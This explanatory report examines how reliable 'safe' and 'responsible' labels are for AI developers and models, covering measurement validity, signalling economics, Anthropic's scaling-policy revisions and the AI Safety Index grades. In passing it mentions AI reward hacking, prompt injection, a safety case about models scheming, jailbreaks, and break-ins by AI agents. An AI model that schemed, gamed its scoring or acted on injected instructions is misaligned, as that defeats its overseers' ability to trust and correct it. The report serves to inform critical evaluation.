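# How reliable are labels such as "safe" and "responsible" for AI developers and models?

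## What a label such as "safe" claims, and what would make it reliable

AI companies call their products safe and themselves responsible. Outside groups grade the companies, researchers score the models, certifying bodies issue certificates, and governments require legal marks. A label is any such word, grade, score, certificate or mark that someone uses to tell outsiders that an AI developer (a company that trains a model) or a model is safe, responsible or trustworthy. Hospitals, banks, ministries and private users depend on labels because few of them could examine a model themselves. A label is reliable to the extent that they can count on it to be true.

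In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, earned the best overall grade of nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a C+. A hospital manager might wonder whether this makes Claude fairly safe, rather unsafe, or just the product of the best company in a weak group. The institute describes its indicators as measures of "responsible conduct", so the grade applies to the developer. She cannot tell from the grade whether to let Claude summarise patient records, because that question is about one use of a model.

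### Developer, model, system, use

A developer is an organization with staff, policies and a budget, while a model is what comes out of training. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 documents from regulators, standards bodies and other institutions, and found that existing definitions often blur the line between a model and a system. They propose defining a model as only the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that connects them. A system is the model plus at least an interface that takes inputs and returns outputs. In practice, it also includes filters, tools, permissions and monitoring.

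Courts and regulators have already had to distinguish between a model and the system built around it. A Chinese court convicted the developers of the chat application AlienChat of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court blamed the application rather than the underlying model, because the parts around the model had elicited the behaviour. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train its model, and lifted the ban after OpenAI added disclosures to the service. The disclosures changed the system, but the model may still have contained any personal data it had absorbed.

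A use is a system at work in a particular place for a particular purpose. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) imagine the same humanoid robot in a care home and in a factory. In the care home it touches frail people who move unpredictably, so its owners have to limit its force and make very sure that its control software is reliable. In the factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important precaution may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. A certificate that the robot is safe for factory use would therefore be of little help in the care home.

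A system that was safe in one setting may not be safe in another, as happened with Boeing's 737 MAX-8 airliner. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing added a subsystem to the airliner and argued to regulators that its good record in a military tanker was enough evidence of safety. The airliner's version differed in important ways, and nobody explained the differences to the pilots. Fatal accidents followed, and the fleet was grounded for well over a year.

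An AI system can also change while its label stays the same, so a certificate issued in March may apply to a rather different system by June. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that many applications run on a model that another company owns and updates on its own schedule, so their operators cannot freeze the configuration that an assessor examined.

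### What the three words mean

Calling an AI system "safe" is a claim about outcomes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology adopts an international standard's definition in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), which is now under revision. By that definition, a safe system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions". Habli (2024), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, prefers "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI", and then asks to whom the risk is unacceptable and in light of what other considerations. Engineers compute risk as the likelihood of a harm times its severity. They can rarely reduce it to zero, so anyone who calls a system safe has also decided how much risk is tolerable, and on whose behalf.

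Specialists use "safe" to refer to different outcomes. AI developers mostly test whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb, while engineers of aircraft and medical devices ask who could get hurt in a specified setting. McDermid and colleagues call the first "upstream" safety and the second "downstream" safety. A model that refuses every question about explosives may still recommend the wrong rate for a syringe pump, so its developer and the hospital could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether it is safe.

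"Responsible" describes conduct. NIST lists responsible design, development and deployment among the things that improve safe operation, which makes responsibility a cause of safety, but either can exist without the other. Kroll and colleagues stress that accidents can happen even when no component has failed and everyone involved has acted in good faith, because of how the parts interact. A careless company can also go a long time without an accident if few people use its product for anything that matters.

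"Trustworthy" is the loosest of the three. NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthiness, including safety, fairness and privacy, and adds that it is only as strong as the weakest of them. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), which defines terms for the chip company NVIDIA, combines safety and security with testing, auditability and conformity to policy. Auditability goes beyond what "safe" and "responsible" claim, because it means that someone other than the developer can check the evidence. If a developer published nothing about a model, outsiders would have no good reason to trust it, even though it could be entirely safe.

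### Whether a model can be safe at all

Most scores and many certificates apply to models. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a serious argument against this in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. Their best example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email that lures the reader to a harmful web page. The email itself mentions a deadline and asks the reader to click on a link, as thousands of honest emails do. The harmful content is on the linked page, which the model never sees, so a developer who wanted the model to refuse all phishing emails would have to make it refuse to write emails at all. The defences that do work, such as spam scanners and lists of blocked addresses, operate where the attack arrives.

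Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that asking whether an AI is safe is meaningful only in a specific context. They suggest that people still treat safety as a property of models because it would be convenient if it were. A company could then determine before release whether its model was safe enough, and everyone would know whom to blame if the guarantee failed.

The essay's claim is narrower than its title suggests. It deals mainly with misuse, and says the argument applies less strongly to accidents, reward hacking (getting a high score on a task by exploiting the scoring) and prompt injection (hiding instructions in content that an AI system reads while it works). It also allows exceptions within misuse. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model needs no context to refuse. The essay originally put intimate images made without consent in the same class,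 but the example was withdrawn because a model cannot know who has consented. It still holds that refusing all requests for nudes is worthwhile for many developers, while refusing all requests for emails is not. So the kinds of misuse a model can handle depend partly on how much its refusals would burden honest users.

Cullen O'Keefe made a similar point two months later in his reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He argues that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or the setting, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. But his claim is about where to intervene, and it can be true even if the bare statement "this model is safe" is uninformative. For example, putting brakes on a car is an intervention on the car, which does not by itself make the car safe on ice.

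Older branches of engineering have tried to certify parts in isolation. The car industry's standard ISO 26262 allows for a "safety element out of context", a component that engineers analyse independently of its use. McDermid and colleagues, one of whom advised on such a case, report that this is difficult. An electric motor, for example, may drive one wheel or a whole axle, and the analyst has to cover every arrangement a customer might choose. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor.

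The remaining parts of the two positions are fairly compatible. Kroll and colleagues say that good results on the model alone are necessary for responsible design but insufficient to establish safety. A tester can truthfully report that a model refused nearly all of a set of criminal requests, or that hidden instructions in web pages misled it in one attempt out of fifty. Such results are relevant to many uses of the model, but none of them establishes that it is safe. They matter more as developers let models act through tools, because the failures that Narayanan and Kapoor set aside then become the main concern.

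A label that calls a model, system or use "safe" needs to specify what would count as unsafe, because it is addressed to people who cannot test the claim themselves and need to know what it rules out. A ladder rated for 150 kilograms fails its rating if it buckles under 140. If a company calls its chatbot safe and names no limit, no event could prove the claim wrong. The broader objection that "safe" means nothing without such a specification is mistaken, because a sound ladder holds whether or not anyone has rated it, and people recognise many dangers without a written standard.

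Google DeepMind's published safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how easily even careful people miss that requirement. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given setting. This one claimed that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports their findings. They praised it as unusually explicit, but it did not clearly define terms that determine whether the claim is true. The reviewers could not establish whether "AI model" meant the network alone or the network with its tools, memory and guardrails. The setting was "internal deployment", which could have meant use by one research group or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.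 "Severe harm" was undefined, so the reviewers supplied their own thresholds, including losses above $1 billion in a single incident.

### From something observed to a label

Even when a label's claim is clear, someone still has to infer the property they care about from what they can observe. A driving licence is a familiar label that relies on this kind of inference, and it can go wrong in several separate ways.

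Consistency is whether repeated or independent ratings of the same thing agree. If two examiners watch the same driving test and only one passes the learner, whether she gets a licence depends on which examiner she is assigned. Validity is whether a measure captures the property it is named after. Two examiners might agree perfectly while both judging how well learners park, which has little to do with how they drive at night in the rain. Agreement is easier to demonstrate than validity, but it proves less. A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers run on many models, can return the same score every time and still omit much of what it should cover, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) singles out predictive validity, which is whether a score forecasts performance in real use. For a driving test, checking this would mean comparing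 the later crashes of drivers who passed easily with those of drivers who barely passed.

Validity is hard to secure because safety, unlike length, cannot be measured directly. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that benchmarks in general measure abstract concepts indirectly, with no definite metric. Raters therefore use proxies, observable features that stand in for the property, just as a driving examiner counts glances at the mirror because she cannot wait thirty years to count accidents.

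A proxy can fail even when the people using it mean well. Kroll and colleagues describe an American program that picked out seriously ill patients for extra care, using past health costs to measure illness. Because of structural inequalities, Black patients spent far less than others with equivalent conditions, so the program systematically underestimated how much care they needed. Its developers had worried explicitly about bias but did not see that their choice of measure introduced it.

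AI safety is often measured through a chain of proxies. A developer wants fewer people to come to harm, but it measures how often its model gives harmful answers. It estimates that from the model's answers to a list of test questions, and uses a second model to judge whether each answer was harmful. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) warns that validity erodes along such chains. Legislators use proxies too, such as the amount of computation used to train a model. Narayanan and Kapoor thought policymakers had settled on their threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations "rather arbitrarily".

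People start gaming a score when they have a reason to care about it, raising the score without improving the property it is meant to measure. Driving instructors drill their pupils on the junctions near the test centre, which raises the pass rate without making the roads safer. In the same way, an AI developer could train a model to refuse the particular questions in a well-known test. This pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down once governments use them for control. A proxy may therefore be valid while nobody pays attention to it, then become unreliable because it has succeeded as a label.

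### Why buyers want labels, and when a label is informative

If buyers ignore labels and cannot judge quality themselves, good products can disappear from the market. The economist George Akerlof explained why in 1970, with used cars as his example. Say a good car is worth $10,000 and a bad one $4,000, half the cars are good, and only the sellers know which. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will offer about $7,000. Owners of good cars who want $9,000 keep them, so the cars still on sale are mostly bad. Buyers work this out, and the price drops towards $4,000. Good cars are no longer sold, although many people would have paid a fair price for them. An AI developer that spends an extra six months on testing faces the same problem. If customers cannot see the difference, they will not pay for it, and a rival that skipped the testing can charge less.

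A believable label would fix this, and Michael Spence explained in 1973 what makes one believable, using university degrees as his example. Employers can infer something about ability from a degree, even if the course taught nothing useful, provided that less able students have to work harder to get it. Similarly, suppose a safety label brings in $10 million of extra sales. If earning it costs a careful developer $4 million and a careless one $15 million, only the careful developer will want it. If it costs both of them $4 million, both will get it, and customers won't be able to use it to tell them apart.

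Expense alone therefore proves little. An expensive audit is worthless as a signal if every developer that pays for it passes. A careless company can write a pledge on its website as easily as a careful one, so the pledge doesn't help distinguish them unless somebody later enforces it. A contract to compensate customers for damage is a better signal because it costs the most for developers whose systems do the most damage.

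AI is worse than Akerlof's used-car market in one respect, because a developer, unlike a car seller, may not know what it is selling and may have reasons to stay ignorant. If its staff found that a model was useful for hacking and had no way to prevent this, the company would have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a hacking tool. Narayanan and Kapoor think companies are better off not finding out, so they want outside parties to lead red teaming, the deliberate search for ways to make a model do harm. They add that outsiders also have funders and interests. A good label for AI therefore often has to rest on new investigation, since the seller may have no private knowledge to reveal.

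### How often a labelled model is safe

Even when a certifier is honest and fairly accurate, its label can be wrong more often than right. Suppose that 20 out of 100 models are safe for a given use, and that a certifier gives its label to 80% of the safe models and, through error or gaming, to 30% of the unsafe ones. Then 16 safe models and 24 unsafe models get the label, so 40% of the labelled models are safe.

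The certifier in this example rejected 70% of the unsafe models, but it still labelled more unsafe models than safe ones because there were so many unsafe models. The reliability of the label depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all models, labelled or not, that are safe. If the base rate is *p*, the share of labelled models that are safe is 0.8*p* / (0.8*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*)).

| Base rate: models safe for this use | Safe among labelled models | Safe among unlabelled models |
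|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 1% |
| 20% | 40% | 7% |
| 50% | 73% | 22% |
| 80% | 91% | 53% |

In every row, labelled models are more likely to be safe than unlabelled ones, but whether the label is informative enough depends on the use. Perhaps most models are safe for drafting letters and few are safe for paying invoices unsupervised. The same certificate would then justify 91% confidence for the letters and 12% for the invoices. Even the 12% is optimistic, because it assumes the certifier makes no more mistakes about the harder task.

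Suppose 20% of models are safe, and a certifier labels 80% of the safe models and 30% of the unsafe ones. Then 40% of labelled models are safe. Labelling every safe model would raise that share to only 45%, while labelling just 10% of unsafe models instead of 30% would raise it to 67%. If the makers of unsafe models learn to game the test until 80% of those models pass too, the share falls to 20%, the same as a buyer would get by picking at random.

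These figures are invented. Real ones would require somebody to settle what counts as unsafe, follow labelled and unlabelled models into use, and record what they do. Short of that, anyone who meets a label can put four questions to it:

1. What exactly bears the label: the developer, a model, a system or a particular use?
2. What did someone observe before awarding it, and how many proxies lie between that observation and harm to people?
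3. Who can change the criterion, or game it, and does the label cost more to those who do not deserve it?
4. Does the label predict behaviour, so that those who carry it go on to do less harm than those who do not?

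## Companies that call themselves responsible: Anthropic's scaling policy and the voluntary pledges

A company that calls itself responsible is judging itself, and it can change the standard it uses. Anthropic went further than most by putting the word in the title of a policy and listing what it would do to deserve it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first safety framework, a published policy that states which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an analysis published by the research organization GovAI.

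### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic (2023) aimed the policy at catastrophes that an AI model causes directly, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It borrowed the structure from the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) paired a degree of capability with the safeguards it would require. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2 because the information it could give an attacker was either available through a search engine or too unreliable to be of much use. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it passed half of a set of tests for early signs that it could copy itself and keep running without human help.

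Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to make its computers secure enough that criminal hackers were unlikely to steal the model's weights (its trained parameters) and a state could steal them only at significant expense. Before releasing the model, Anthropic had to let world-class experts attack it with all its protections switched on, probably for many dozens of hours per topic. Anthropic could release the model only if the experts got no information that would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe.

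A model can become dangerous partway through training, so Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", roughly the computing power that training would have taken without any improvement in methods. It also promised a sixfold safety margin. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, it should start failing the tests at 100. A model tested at 99 would pass, but its next test would come at 396, still well short of 600. If a model failed before the ASL-3 safeguards were ready, Anthropic promised to pause training, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to.

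The pledge to pause was potentially a good signal, because a developer that had neglected its security would have to stop for longer than one that had prepared. But enforcement was weak. Anthropic's own board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of the company's governing bodies. The policy also allowed much looser rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

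Anthropic nevertheless encouraged people to rely on the pledge. Its statement *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which welcomed the British government's support for such policies, called the pledge "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the company's policy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected further examples in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic employee, told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that anyone who missed them had not read the document. Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind Anthropic even if it later wanted to back out.

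### Changes before 2026

The criteria began to change within about a year. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and listed several lapses, which are still in the update log on its website (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished its latest round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and Anthropic had not explicitly designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin. It judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing such small failures, but it responded by extending the testing interval from three months to six and no longer requiring a specific margin. It argued that rushing made the tests worse and that nobody could yet predict the margin with confidence.

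In March 2025 Anthropic withdrew its promise to define the tests for each safety level before developing models at the level below. In May 2025 it activated the ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, and in the same month it narrowed them so that security at that level no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's reason was that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees capable of stealing one hardly affected that danger. That may well be right, but "ASL-3" stood for a weaker standard in June than it had in April.

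The second version of the policy, from 2024, also had a broader escape clause than the first. If a rival was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own, provided that it acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund conclude that all of the company's commitments were therefore conditional in principle. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, still opened by describing itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place.

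### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
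| Safeguards not ready | Anthropic pauses training or delays release, with an exit if rivals lag | Anthropic must delay only in two scenarios that depend on competitors |
| Help with chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards, with higher levels to follow for more capable models | Safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3, even for novel weapons |
| Theft of models by states | Stronger security promised for more capable models | Stronger security recommended to the industry |
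| Automated AI research | A case that risks are acceptable, once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | One higher threshold, with goals for the company and a "strong argument" recommended to the industry |
| Overall level of risk | No regular report | A Risk Report every three to six months |

Whatever its competitors do, Anthropic must still maintain its ASL-3 protections, publish the Risk Reports, let staff report violations anonymously, and commission an outside review about once a year. The review covers whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether the results were safe. Anthropic must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals for its safety work, but it calls these goals public targets rather than "hard commitments". Missing every goal would therefore not break the policy, though failing to publish a roadmap would.

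Anthropic must delay in two scenarios, both involving what it calls a "highly capable" model, one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into a single year. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then hold back until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It must then match their level of protection, and delay until it does. Neither duty applies in a close race where one rival is careless, which is when people would most want someone to slow down. Anthropic also decides for itself whether the evidence is clear or strong.

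According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's old policy started from a high level of protection, which the company could lower if others fell short. The new policy starts from a lower level, and Anthropic goes higher only if others do or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund also stress that Anthropic did not remove any safeguard already in place.

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it chose, and by July, in version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* stated that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases outside the listed scenarios. Every company is free to pause, so stating this adds little. Another change tightened the rules by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report and requiring the Trust's approval of the reviewers. Version 3.4 loosened the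 rule on sharing the complete report internally. Anthropic had promised to show it to all staff with regular clearance, who could object if the public version hid too much, but now has to show it to at least 200 employees.

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gives three main reasons for the rewrite. It had hoped that governments would step in as models became more dangerous, but they have moved slowly. Some of the later safeguards may be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research institute RAND considers security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. The policy adds that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

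The remaining reason is that Anthropic often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, which matters for any label that depends on one. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end.

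Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a less flattering reason for it in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Under the old rules, Anthropic would have had to stop or slow down, perhaps for years, if it found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made any unreasonable judgements as a result. But a pause could only be as reliable as the measurement that triggered it, and a heavier penalty gave the people measuring more reason to reach a reassuring answer.

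On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. It admitted that this was becoming difficult to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later its new policy abolished the threshold. Anthropic had meanwhile published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, which gave readers some of the analysis that crossing the threshold would have required. But outsiders still had no way of knowing whether the model was really below the threshold or whether Anthropic was reluctant to accept the requirements that came with crossing it.

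Karnofsky expects Risk Reports to be more honest because an unwelcome conclusion no longer forces the company to stop. This is plausible, but an honest report doesn't necessarily protect anyone. Williams and Freund point out that if Anthropic published a finding of unacceptable risk and released the model anyway, the public would react much less than it would to a pause. They were initially rather negative about the rewrite but came to favor it, because they think admitting real constraints is better than retaining promises that nobody will follow in practice. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact.

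The harsher critics mostly do not want the old policy back. Habryka, whom Mowshowitz quotes at length, calls it "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic should never have published it. Mowshowitz is glad that the company announced the change openly instead of quietly breaking its word later. They argue that Anthropic benefited for more than two years from a promise that other people relied on, and that people should now be less willing to believe it. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that the company was binding itself, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

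Karnofsky has a good case about the wording of the old policy, but the critics are more persuasive about its reliability as a label. Few people who hear that a company has promised to stop before things get dangerous read the amendment procedure, and Anthropic's own employees told those who asked that the promise was firm.

In July 2026, the reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped commitments to pause near specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Axios notes that several of them are prominent advocates with strong concerns about advanced AI, which could affect how they judge the change. But Karnofsky, who favours the change, expects no more of these pledges than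 they do, and does not believe that any frontier company would pause for long because of such a policy.

The old policy changed Anthropic's behaviour in at least one respect. Karnofsky credits it with the company's defence against jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to answer requests it should refuse, in this case about chemical and biological weapons. The defence relies on classifiers, programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Making them work required many teams with other priorities to cooperate, put up with complaints from customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and coordinate with the partners that sell access to Claude. He thinks this would not have happened without a public goal that the leadership supported. This is an insider's opinion about his own project, and he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. But it fits the rest of the record. Anthropic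 kept its commitment to the ASL-3 standard, which it says it met at reasonable cost, but withdrew the commitment that could have stopped it from training new models.

### Scores for pledges

Voluntary pledges to governments raise the same problem and are less detailed. In 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments from AI companies. Seven companies signed in July and eight more in September. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) groups the commitments under three duties: to make sure products are safe before release, to secure models and systems, and to earn the public's trust. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation covered the same issues.

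The July version applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". A company could therefore promise to make its products safe before release without taking on any obligation for the product it was already selling, or for new models that were less powerful than the best of 2023. The White House reworded the scope when the second group signed. People who heard that fifteen companies had promised safe products would hardly have guessed that the promise covered only certain models.

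Researchers can score companies on what they pledge or what they do, and the difference matters. Later in 2023 the British government published 42 best practices for AI safety, and six companies released their safety policies at its request. In a rapid review, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues (2023) gave each company two points for every practice its policy met, one for a "maybe" and none otherwise. At least two people checked each score. Anthropic got 82% of the possible points, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%.

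These percentages measure what companies had written. Anthropic came first partly because it was the only company that had published a scaling policy, whose central pledge it withdrew in 2026. Amazon's response was short, and it lost points for practices it didn't mention but may have been following. A low score could therefore mean that a company was careless or only that it wrote little.

The individual practices are more informative than the totals. All six companies met the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety, though the reviewers suspected that its wording was too broad. None met the practices of letting outsiders examine their training data or preparing to withdraw a model quickly if people seriously misused it. A developer can meet the first by paying for research it might have done anyway. The other two would require it to show outsiders data it would rather keep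 private, or to take a product off the market.

### What the companies did in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in August and September 2026, after break-ins by AI agents. By then both had weakened their pledges to pause, so neither was still firmly committed to doing so.

A training pause is expensive because hardware sits idle or does less valuable work, and it gives rivals time to catch up. But after a widely publicized break-in, even a careless company would probably pause, since customers and regulators would punish it for carrying on. The pauses are therefore decent evidence that these companies will accept losses once something has visibly gone wrong. They are weaker evidence that either company would do what the 2023 policy had promised and stop because of a warning from its own tests, before any harm and with nobody outside watching.

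They also leave the sceptics' predictions mostly intact. Karnofsky had doubted that a policy would make a company pause, and in this case incidents prompted the pause. Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused "for an extended period, in a way that is importantly costly", and halting part of its training falls short of that. The halt would count for more if Anthropic had set conditions for resuming beforehand, as it did in 2023. Under those earlier conditions, if a model came close to the next level of risk, training could not restart until the company had defined that level and put its security measures in place.

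Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a clearer case of a costly signal. The company gave up a contract over limits on the use of its models. A developer that did not care about those limits would have had no reason to give up the money. Mowshowitz, who puts little trust in Anthropic's promises, credits it with standing up for what it believed in. He has more hope for stands a company takes now than for stands it says it will take later.

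The dispute is evidence about Anthropic's conduct as a supplier, but has little bearing on whether Claude does what its users want. It also doesn't show that the company avoids military work, since a company can refuse some military uses and sell to the military for others. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that companies which once broadly prohibited such work, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had changed a great deal. People who think all military work is wrong will not consider a company responsible just because it refused some of it, though others may admire those refusals.

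Companies that sign the White House accord of 29 September 2026, a new voluntary pledge, promise internal controls and an outside auditor. The auditor could improve on the 2023 commitments, because someone other than the company would look at the evidence. The value of the audit depends on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see, and whether the public learns the result. Anthropic's conditions for reviewers of its Risk Reports would be a reasonable minimum. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff, they should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income, and they may publish their disagreements.

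## Grading companies by expert panel: the AI Safety Index

Grading by an outside panel avoids one weakness of a pledge, which is that the company sets its own standard. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, has published four editions of its AI Safety Index since November 2024. In each edition, independent experts grade AI companies from A+ to F. Anthropic's C+ comes from the latest edition, Summer 2026.

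### From evidence to a grade

The institute first picks the companies to grade. For Summer 2026 it chose nine, using a public leaderboard of model capability from 11 April and considering which companies were still investing in advanced models. It included at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but the institute kept it for one more edition.

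It then collects evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. Risk Assessment covers a company's tests for dangerous capabilities, and Current Harms covers benchmark scores, safeguards and incidents. Safety Frameworks covers published policies of the kind Anthropic introduced in 2023. Existential Safety covers whether a company could keep control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Governance and Accountability covers company structure and whistleblower protection, and Information Sharing covers disclosure, voluntary commitments and lobbying.

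The staff gathered public material up to 3 June 2026, including technical reports, policies, interviews and news stories. They also sent each company 35 questions about matters companies rarely disclose, such as how independent their outside testers are. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

Seven reviewers, most of them professors, received this evidence. Each graded only the domains within their expertise, and gave every company one letter per domain, not one per indicator. The institute did not weight the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer could base a Current Harms grade mainly on benchmarks and another mainly on lawsuits. On the scale it provided for Risk Assessment, a C means partial tests, little outside input and serious harms "mostly controlled", while an A requires independent review and no potential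 for serious harm. The scale therefore mixes how well a company tests with how dangerous its products are, and reviewers have to decide how to grade a company that tests badly but whose model could do little damage.

Finally, the institute turns the letter grades into numbers. An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0 and a D 1.0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. The institute averages the reviewers' numbers in each domain, then averages the six domains. Information Sharing, with ten indicators, therefore counts as much as Safety Frameworks, with four.

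| Company | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
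| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Readers can roughly check the overall scores against the letter grades. Anthropic's six letters are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55, but its published score is 2.66. The two differ because the institute averages the reviewers' numbers before it converts anything back into letters, and it appears to round down when it does. Anthropic's overall grade is a C+ (2.3), although 2.66 is much closer to a B- (2.7). If its average in Risk Assessment was 2.6, that grade would also appear as a C+, and anyone working from the letters would count only 2.3. The same check gives too low a figure for all nine companies, as one would expect from rounding down.

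Small differences in the scores mean very little. Suppose five reviewers graded a domain and one of them raised a company's grade by a single step, say from C to C+. That would add 0.3 ÷ 5 ÷ 6 = 0.01 to the company's overall score, which is the whole gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Two such changes would have given OpenAI a C+, and four would have given Anthropic a B-. The institute lists OpenAI with a C in its table but a C+ in its text. The broad tiers are much more stable, since it would take about 70 such changes to raise Meta to Google DeepMind's score.

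The grades are supposed to follow absolute standards, and by those standards no company did well. But readers tend to remember the order. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) opens by saying that independent experts consider Anthropic "the safest AI company in the world". Krishan sees a contradiction because the same experts criticised Anthropic's military work, but none of them had called the company safe. Reports can also get the order wrong. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* swapped two companies, putting DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth.

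### What the reviewers had in front of them

The indicators differ in what they observe. Some concern documents, meaning anything a company has published, signed or said. Others concern its conduct, and a few concern how its models behave in tests. A rough sorting gives these numbers:

| Domain | Documents | Conduct | Model behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Current Harms | 0 | 5 | 4 |
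| Safety Frameworks | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Existential Safety | 1 | 3 | 0 |
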